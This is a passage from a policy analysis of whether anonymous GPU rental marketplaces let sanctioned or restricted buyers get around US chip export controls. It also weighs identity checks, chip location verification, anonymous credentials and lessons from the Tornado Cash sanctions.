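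The lower end of the range, 670,000, is based on press reports about what Chinese companies rent. King thinks the true number is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. But the figure leaves out rentals that the press didn't report, and King knows of no cloud provider that publishes its own figure or gives it to the US government. Analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used a simulation to estimate about 1 million.

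IAPS's estimate of a 60 percent increase also depends on how much computing power China already has. The estimate implies that China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 into China by the end of 2025, and that these made up roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, in which case the same rentals would add only a third. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 2.7 or 2.8 million, depending on the method, but that includes rented chips.

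Even the lowest of these estimates is far more than the marketplaces could supply, at about 2,700 times the number of GPUs on Akash in June.

### The companies that rented

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through clouds in other countries. Tencent's deal for 15,000 Blackwells was worth $1.2 billion. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved computing power for five to seven years. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, reportedly gained access to Blackwells through a Malaysian cloud company, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance*. If the 2,300 Blackwells that INF Tech used in Indonesia were B200s, that rental was about seven times the current BIS limit.

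These cases are known from news reports rather than court records, but they are fairly believable because contracts this large leave written records and the companies had little reason to hide the deals.

Regulated cloud providers also took this business. In *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*, Osawa and Holmes of The Information reported that Google and Microsoft offered to rent Chinese customers Nvidia chips located outside China. A Chinese company that could rent from Google had little need for an anonymous marketplace.

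Some renters did have reason to hide their identity. The United States blacklisted iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, in 2019. CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* cites a Financial Times report that iFlytek rented A100s, the generation before the H100, through third parties. In July 2026, the US government accused Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of using Nvidia chips at a facility in Thailand. CNBC later reported that Moonshot had also tried to get access in Europe, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules*. The government's accusation is stronger evidence than a claim from an anonymous source, but no court has tested it. In both cases, the alleged route was an intermediary or a data centre, and there was no sign of a permissionless market.

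### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that the company bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, a figure from Bloomberg's review of trade records, and rented much of it to Alibaba. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, according to the Associated Press (2026). Only the suspected diversion, not the rentals, would clearly have broken the law at the time.

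On 23 November, the Commerce Department filed a rule that put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the department's reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. The rule does not state that any diversion occurred. The Justice Department has an open criminal investigation but has not charged Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Bloomberg reports that another of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba unit. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

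Reuters found financing records for up to 764 AI servers in China, worth $270 million, with links to Megaspeed's former owner, Alice Huang. Head Topics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) notes that the records don't show whether the servers contained banned chips or how they reached China.

The Entity List decision may also have less effect than it appears to. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official, criticised the department for leaving out a designation that extends the listing to more foreign-made goods. He expects the listing to have little effect because most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan. But according to the article, a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made.

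A passport check on renters would have revealed little in this case. Nvidia knew who Megaspeed was and sold to it until June 2025. The dispute is about where the hardware went and who ultimately used it.

### The 2024 report on hidden renters

The Wall Street Journal's 2024 article comes closest to documenting restricted buyers on a pseudonymous market. It describes Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner who persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for servers with H100s. In June 2024, his company installed more than 300 of these servers in a Brisbane data centre for Chinese customers. At eight GPUs per server, that would be about 2,400 H100s, or three times the current BIS limit.

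Other publications' accounts differ on how well the customers hid. Law in Action's *US-China Locked in Perpetual Cat and Mouse Game*, whose text stays close to the Journal's, says Chinese engineers work with brokers and "sometimes" mask their identity with techniques from cryptocurrency. Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China* also describes only some of them as anonymous. But OECD's *Chinese Firms Bypass US Sanctions to Secure Nvidia H100 AI Compute* (2024), an AI-generated summary, says Chinese firms themselves rented the Brisbane servers through smart contracts and crypto payments, with the help of anonymous middlemen. The more cautious versions don't support that much detail.

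Wccftech's *Chinese Engineers Reportedly Accessing NVIDIA's High-End AI Chips* calls the services "decentralized" in its headline, but the article describes brokers. A broker finds customers and arranges deals, which Akash's software does without anyone's approval. Aw set out to serve Chinese companies, so he probably knew roughly who his customers were. The case is good evidence that Chinese engineers used crypto tools to conceal some rentals from outsiders. It doesn't show that a stranger with a crypto wallet rented 2,400 H100s, or that any of these customers used Akash or Vast.ai.

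### Buyers from other countries

These cases all concern China, so they can't show whether Russian, Iranian or North Korean buyers rent on marketplaces. A vendor in Shenzhen told a reporter that he sells Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians, according to Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. This is limited evidence, since it is one seller's unverified claim and concerns hardware rather than rentals.

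North Korean hackers hold stolen crypto, which they could use to rent GPUs on marketplaces that require only a wallet, but it isn't known whether they do. They might prefer to use someone else's cloud account. A thief with a company's password can run machines at the company's expense, and the cloud provider's records will point to the company first. The cases above don't show how often criminals choose this over a marketplace.

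### Which route suits which buyer

The table compares four ways to get advanced chips. The prices are for different chips and dates, so they allow only a rough comparison. The entries for stolen accounts are inferences from how cloud accounts work.

| Route | Quantity | Price | Reliability | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a data centre outside China | Thousands of chips | $7.19 an hour for a B300 in late November | Contracts can last years, but large rentals to restricted companies now need a licence | Low, unless a shell company or broker signs |
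| Grey-market purchase in China | Often one server at a time | About $3 million for eight B300s | Delivery takes weeks, and stock runs out | The seller knows the buyer, but no host can inspect the work |
| GPU marketplace | Eight H100-class chips in one place, in tests | $1.33 to $1.93 an hour for an H100 | The host can disconnect at any time | A wallet or email address, though the host may see the job |
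| Stolen cloud account | Whatever the victim's account allows | Nothing for the thief | Ends when the victim or the cloud notices | Records point first to the victim |

A large Chinese laboratory needs thousands of chips, so a marketplace is a poor substitute for a data centre. Buying chips in China is possible but very expensive. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) reports prices that resellers gave the South China Morning Post, and compares them with $770,000 to $1.2 million for a similar server in the United States. At the Chinese price, 1,000 B300s would cost $375 million, while renting the same number abroad for a year would cost about $63 million.

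The laboratory also has legal options. The US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. These chips may not all have been delivered. King cites a reported limit of 75,000 H200s per customer. Under the new rule, the laboratory can also rent computing power in Texas without a BIS licence.

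A marketplace would also be awkward for a restricted buyer's data. Slashdot's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge US Chip Curbs Flying Suitcases of Hard Drives* quotes a 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese companies were taking their data abroad to use American chips. A company that goes to that trouble values its data highly, and probably wouldn't copy it to thirty strangers' machines.

A small sanctioned institute might need only one server for a few months, and if it is in China, it can probably rent one there. An older Financial Times report, cited in Wccftech's *NVIDIA's AI Chip Renting Services In China Are Much Cheaper*, found that small Chinese cloud providers charged $6 an hour for eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States. Supplies have since tightened, but a Shenzhen reseller said in late 2026 that he could still offer A100s, H100s and H200s when B300s were out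 of stock. The institute could also buy smuggled chips. According to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024), smugglers brought in too few for a technology giant but enough for small research institutions.

An institute in Tehran has a stronger reason to use a marketplace. It probably has fewer advanced chips nearby, and American sanctions and the lack of an international payment card both keep it out of ordinary cloud services. If it can get cryptocurrency, it needs only a wallet to get around both barriers.

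**A criminal group** has the most to gain from a marketplace of the three buyers. It may want one powerful server for an afternoon and be willing to restart if a host disconnects. The rent is small compared with the proceeds of a successful attack, and the group can pay from a new wallet each time. A stolen account is cheaper, but the group has to steal it first and then finish before the victim notices. If the group needs only a smaller model, it can avoid both problems by running it on a gaming card at home.

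Permissionless GPU marketplaces are most useful to buyers who need little computing power and have a strong reason to hide. These buyers are also the least likely to be found by journalists and investigators.

### What the shortage of cases shows

Large deals leave records that reporters can search. Bloomberg used trade records to estimate Megaspeed's purchases, and Reuters used a Chinese credit registry to find the 764 servers. Someone who rents $40 of computing power with a new wallet appears in neither. Akash's public ledger records the rental, but nothing there distinguishes it from the rentals of many innocent customers.

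If there were fifty small restricted renters, each with a 2 percent chance of becoming publicly known, the chance that none had come to light would still be 36 percent. The 2 percent is only an illustration, but it shows why a lack of known cases is weak evidence that small restricted renters are absent. A rental of thousands of GPUs would be much harder to hide. It would require several times Akash's total capacity, and on any market it would involve hosts who could recognise an exceptional customer.

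Most Chinese companies also had no need to hide before 19 November, so the small number seen on pseudonymous markets is weak evidence of what they will do now. People under US sanctions had a reason to hide all along, so if these marketplaces attract restricted buyers, sanctioned people are the most likely to have used them already.

### The argument that the new rule will push buyers to marketplaces

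Before the rule, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. Cloud access has become harder for large renters to get. Even before BIS acted, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business must come from customers outside China, according to Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026).

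World Journal's *資料中心消化算力 尋求美國買家* reports that the Singapore banks DBS, OCBC and UOB have joined Citi and Standard Chartered in reviewing their data centre clients to learn more about who uses the chips. An operator that depends on loans may now turn away a customer it would have accepted in October, but a hobbyist on Akash has no lender to satisfy.

The rule may also have created more supply for marketplaces. Ronit Jain runs Liquid Compute, which tracks prices at more than 200 data centre companies. He says operators in Asia that sold to Chinese customers have spare capacity and are trying to sell it to Americans, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. If some list their machines on a marketplace instead, restricted buyers might find larger groups of GPUs there than testers did in 2025.

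### The argument that they will go elsewhere

The rule displaces only companies that need more computing power than the BIS limit, and marketplaces can rarely supply that much in one place. A company that needs less can usually still rent from an ordinary data centre under its own name, so it has little reason to hide. Marketplaces are mainly useful to a company that needs a large total amount of computing power but can split the work among many hosts, as in generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

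The scale also makes a general move to marketplaces implausible. To supply 1 percent of the 670,000 H100-equivalents, Akash would need 6,700, about 27 times as many GPUs as it had in June.

Large companies have better alternatives to these markets, including American data centres, shell companies, licensed H200s and smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* mentions that B300s were found in a data centre used by China Telecom, so large organisations may already have access to chips they cannot legally import. Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese technology giants are moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to domestic suppliers Huawei, Enflame and T-Head.

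### Prices since November

The early evidence mostly concerns prices and idle hardware. Liquid Compute's index for B300 rentals fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Inside China, one reseller said B300 rental rates had risen by nearly 10 percent since mid-November. If Chinese customers had switched to other sellers abroad, the foreign price should have fallen less. The opposite price movements suggest that many of them have had to look for chips at home.

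But Jain says the foreign price was already falling during October, before BIS announced the rule, so the rule can't explain all of the drop. The index covers data centre companies, so it wouldn't reflect a few hundred new customers on Akash. The Chinese figure comes from a single reseller, which has a commercial interest.

Hardware has also come onto the market. Jack Duhamel, president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI infrastructure, told CNBC that sellers had proposed deals for thousands of B300s since the announcement. Two other people told CNBC that the chips were originally meant for data centres that would have served Chinese renters. This supports the view that the rule disrupted large contracts, but it doesn't show where the renters went.

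Many restricted companies may not have left their current operators yet, because operators that already served them have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If the operators then lose these customers and some turn to Akash, they would need to rent only a few hundred GPUs to take every idle machine on the network, and the public ledger would show the jump in demand.

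## Whether identity checks could be enforced on an open network

Nobody can bar a renter from all of Akash, so a duty to check renters would have to fall on the firm that runs the website, the companies that handle the money, the hosts or the sellers of chips. A government could also require chips to report their location.

### The website

The firm that holds the customer's account is the easiest to regulate. The cloud identification proposal in the Federal Register targets providers whose foreign customers "sign up for or maintain accounts", a description that fits Vast.ai well.

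The operator of Akash Console could also check customers who pay by card, since it can link their rentals to an email address and a payment. It could limit the cost by checking only people who want a chip that BIS controls, since Console already withholds those chips from trial users. Customers who want other chips, such as the RTX 3090, would not have to show a passport.

This misses renters who use their own wallets. Strict checks on Console might even increase the number of these renters, because some honest customers would rather set up a wallet than upload a passport.

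### Card processors and stablecoin issuers

A card processor sees the cardholder's name, the marketplace and the amount, but not which GPUs the customer rents. It could still refuse to handle payments for any marketplace that doesn't identify its customers. This would take the processor little effort, since the marketplace would do most of the checking. On Akash, however, it would affect only customers who pay by card, whom a bank has already identified.

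Stablecoins are crypto tokens whose issuer aims to keep them at a fixed price, usually one dollar. Tether and Circle, the largest issuers, can freeze the tokens held at a particular address, and Circle did so to the Tornado Cash addresses that OFAC listed in August 2022. An issuer can follow its tokens on a public ledger, but it usually doesn't know who holds them. Freezing therefore works against a wallet that investigators have already linked to somebody, but it doesn't screen new wallets. No company can freeze AKT, Akash's own token.

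### Individual hosts

Every rental needs a host, so requiring hosts to check customers would leave the fewest gaps, but it would also be the most expensive approach. In December 2025, before the remote-access rule, Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* advised operators to have customers certify how they would use the machines, renew that certification regularly and accept audits. The law firm put the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

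A large data centre can absorb such costs. A host with eight H100s, all rented around the clock at Akash's advertised price, takes in about $255 a day, so one maximum penalty would equal about four years of revenue. BIS probably wouldn't seek the maximum from an honest small host, but the host might not want to rely on that. Someone who rents out a gaming card at home can't realistically audit anybody.

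Separate checks by every host would also be bad for privacy. A lawful renter who used thirty hosts would have to send a passport to each of them, including some hobbyists, which multiplies the risk of leaks that worries CDT. Hosts would do better to accept only wallets that another organisation has checked. Akash's whitelist already lets a host do this by hand, but no organisation issues a list of checked wallets.

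### Sellers of chips

The remote-access rule relies heavily on sellers, which must ask about a foreign data centre's customer checks and, according to National Law Review, keep records of them. Sellers never see the renters, and they have little power over a host that buys its chips second-hand or needs no more of them.

Nvidia has started to use its power as a seller. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November the company said it would make "neoclouds" outside the United States install its free monitoring tool. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool runs on the server and sends Nvidia data about the hardware, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Customers can use the tool to show BIS which chips they have and where the chips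 are.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. King estimates that chip makers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and 2025, which suggests that the tool covers no more than a percent or two of the total. Nvidia has not announced a deadline or a penalty for neoclouds that refuse. The tool supports the H100's generation and the two after it, but not the generation that includes the RTX 4090, which many home hosts own.

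### Location verification

A chip can also help prove its location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a popular method, in which a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip answers with a digital signature that identifies it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, could not answer a server there in less than about 25 milliseconds. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away or have a poor connection.

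The method seems cheap. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that the necessary software update would cost less than $1 million, and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Still, his account is plausible, since Reuters reported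 in 2025 that Google was already tracking AI chips in its own data centres.

A more serious concern is that a dishonest owner could fake a chip's location. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* objects that a draft of the bill did not specify how to verify a location if someone had compromised the secure part of the chip, or what would happen to users who falsified the signals. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that software is easier to fool than purpose-built hardware, but argues that it would still deter large smugglers, who would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

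The bill they are debating, the Chip Security Act, is close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill when Eastland wrote, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

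The Chip Security Act may not lead to location pings. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version does not compel companies to build in tracking or remote shut-off, and that the Commerce Secretary could waive parts of it. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" would count as one. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could prepare for inspections they expected. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is supported by the practice of nuclear inspectors, who make unannounced visits for the same reason.

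None of these mechanisms identifies a renter because, as TecnoAndroid points out, knowing where a chip is does not establish who is using it. A perfect location check could confirm that a host's H100s were in Frankfurt without revealing that a Shanghai laboratory was renting them. Location checks could still help indirectly if they showed officials how many chips were at each site. Officials could then question only the few operators with more than 758 H100s about their customers. The AI Overwatch Act, which is going into the same defence bill, addresses rentals more directly. According to Eastland, it includes provisions to stop Chinese AI firms from remotely using advanced chips in foreign data centres.

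### The totalling problem

Any rule with a size threshold needs someone to add up a customer's use, but on an open network one renter may use many hosts and appear under many identities.

Each host can count the GPUs it rents to each wallet. On Akash, anybody can count the GPUs a wallet is renting across all hosts, because the ledger is public. But the threshold applies to a renter, who may own several wallets, and the ledger doesn't show which wallets belong to the same renter. A company such as Vast.ai has records of every rental on its marketplace, along with payment details and login addresses, so it has a much better chance of noticing that two accounts belong to the same person.

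BIS avoids part of the problem by counting computing power at each data centre, but this doesn't work well when a renter can use many small sites.

### Reports from hosts

Hosts could report their rentals to the government, which could then combine the reports. Heim and Egan wanted regional reports from cloud companies and suggested that these go only to the government, to reduce problems with competition law.

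Such reports could support an identity check but couldn't replace one. On Akash, they would mostly repeat what the ledger already shows, though hosts could add how their GPUs are connected and where the renter's connection appears to come from. To combine reports about the same renter, officials would need a name or number that stays the same from one host to the next. Private set intersection, which Egan and Heim suggested for comparing customer lists, has the same limit, because it finds no match if the renter used a different wallet with each host.

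### Checks on fast-linked clusters only

Another reply is to check identities only when someone rents a large group of GPUs with fast links between them. One host usually owns the whole cluster, so it can see how much the customer is renting without comparing records with other hosts. Heim and Egan note that the type of cluster also helps a provider distinguish training from other work.

Such a rule would affect very few people. If it started at 64 linked GPUs, it would exempt every home host and every renter of a single server. The hosts it covered would have enough revenue from each customer to pay for a proper review of ownership.

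Checks on clusters would be a reasonable way to watch for large training runs. They would miss training spread over ordinary internet connections, but that training is less efficient. More seriously, they would miss work that needs no fast links between servers, such as running a finished model or generating attempts for reinforcement learning. They would also do nothing about a criminal who needs eight GPUs.

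### Credentials without names

A third approach would let renters prove that they are allowed to rent without revealing who they are. A bank or identity company would check the renter's documents and ownership once, then sign a digital statement that the renter is neither a restricted company nor on OFAC's list. The renter would show each host a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the host verify that the renter holds a valid statement without learning the renter's name.

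Tornado Cash uses the same kind of mathematics. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) explains that a user who withdraws coins proves that they know a secret attached to an earlier deposit, without revealing which deposit. Each withdrawal also includes a number that is unique to the deposit but doesn't identify it, so that nobody can withdraw the same deposit twice.

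A similar number could solve much of the totalling problem. Suppose each credential contains a secret number *s*, and *m* stands for the current month. The renter would have to show every host the tag

tag = H(*s*, *m*)

and prove that it was correct. H is a hash function, which turns its input into a number that nobody can feasibly work backwards from. A renter with thirty wallets would have the same tag on all of them, so anyone could add up its rentals without learning its name. In the next month it would have a new tag.

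A longer-lasting tag would allow more kinds of limit to be enforced but give the renter less privacy. BIS's limit concerns how much computing power a company has at one time, so a tag that lasted a month would be enough. A threshold in FLOP would need a tag that lasted as long as a training run, perhaps many months, and everyone could follow the renter's activity throughout.

Credentials would spread the cost of a check over many rentals, and hosts would not hold passport copies that could leak. They would also stop an AI agent from renting with only a wallet, at least from hosts that required them. But the scheme depends on honest and careful issuers, who would have to link all the subsidiaries of a Shenzhen parent to one secret, or each would count as a separate renter. Credentials would have to expire quickly because sanctions lists change often. A holder could also lend one to someone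 else. BIS would have to decide whether an anonymous proof meets its demand for records of customer checks. Akash's token holders could vote to build the requirement into the network's software, but they have little commercial reason to unless hosts or customers ask for it.

### What sanctions did to Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is the best-measured case of government pressure on software that no company controls. Its transactions are on public ledgers, so researchers could count them before and after OFAC listed it on 8 August 2022. Besides Cristodaro and colleagues, the main measurements come from *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) and *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues.

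| Study | Data | Measure | Change after the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cristodaro and colleagues | Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, to June 2025 | Weekly deposits and withdrawals | Down more than 90% within a month |
| *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* | Public ledger data to 1 October 2022 | Daily deposits | Down about 83% |
| Brownworth and colleagues | Ethereum | Transaction volume | Down about 72% |

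All the studies found a steep fall in use, though they cover different periods and use different measures. On Ethereum, the largest of the three networks, Cristodaro and colleagues counted more than 3,800 deposits a week before the listing and a few hundred deposits and withdrawals afterwards. Use did not noticeably recover in the three months after the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

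Some users stayed, and 487 addresses deposited about $63 million in the first eight weeks. Brownworth and colleagues found that most of the Ethereum pools later held more than they had before the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues instead describe a lasting outflow, but their totals for deposits and withdrawals imply that about 148,000 ETH (Ethereum's currency) remained in June 2025. The sanctions clearly drove away most of the activity, but it is much less clear that they drove away the people OFAC was targeting.

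Pressure on intermediaries explains only part of the fall. The listing also made it illegal for Americans to use the service, and Dutch authorities arrested one of its developers two days later. Brownworth and colleagues found that users reacted most strongly, and that companies further from the user cooperated less. Ethermine, the mining company that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, stopped handling them, but others continued. After a lower court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, several large firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks began leaving out Tornado Cash transactions. Two firms then accounted for more than half of the blocks that still included them. The service kept running, but it depended on very few companies.

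Enforcement is easier in some ways and harder in others for GPU marketplaces than for Tornado Cash. A GPU has an owner, a physical address and an electricity bill, so officials can visit the data centre that houses it, which they can't do with a smart contract. Large clusters are also hard to replace. If the two or three hosts with enough linked GPUs started checking their renters, a new host could not quickly take their place, whereas one willing firm could keep processing Tornado Cash transactions.

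However, a fall of 70 to 90 percent is a poor forecast of what identity checks would do to Akash. Tornado Cash hides each user among its other users, so every departure made it less useful to those who remained, whereas a rented H100 works just as well if every other renter has left. Identity checks would also be much milder than sanctions, since lawful renters could keep using the market.

### The burden on lawful users and the risk of moving abroad

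Most of the people who would have to pass these checks have done nothing wrong. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial companies in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion on compliance in 2022. They argue that compliance would cost far less in computing if the threshold for checks were high, because cloud companies would check very few customers, while banks check every one. This argument supports checks on large clusters and counts against requiring a passport for every $5 rental, which would burden students and hobbyists the most.

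On Akash, business could move abroad without anyone moving a machine or a company. If American hosts had to check renters and Brazilian hosts did not, a renter could avoid the check by accepting a Brazilian host's bid. American hosts would lose income, and the American government whatever influence it had over the rental. Heim and Egan therefore want the United States to agree on common rules with the countries that have the most data centres, starting with allies such as the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. They expect data-protection laws and the need for nearby servers to slow any move to countries with laxer rules at first.

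This problem affects export controls less than identity rules for American companies, because export controls apply to the chip wherever it goes. Morrison Foerster notes that a covered American chip remains subject to the remote-access rule even inside a server made abroad. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter limits on chip sales on countries that tolerate evasion. These threats should influence a government that wants large data centres, but they may do little about a few hundred GPUs in private homes, which that government may not know about either.

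Pressure on foreign buyers could also reduce demand for American chips. Transformer reports a concern that governments that distrust tracked chips will turn to Huawei, although Huawei's chips were well behind Nvidia's in quality and supply when the article appeared in 2025. If hosts switched to Huawei chips, neither Nvidia's monitoring tool nor the Chip Security Act would cover their machines.
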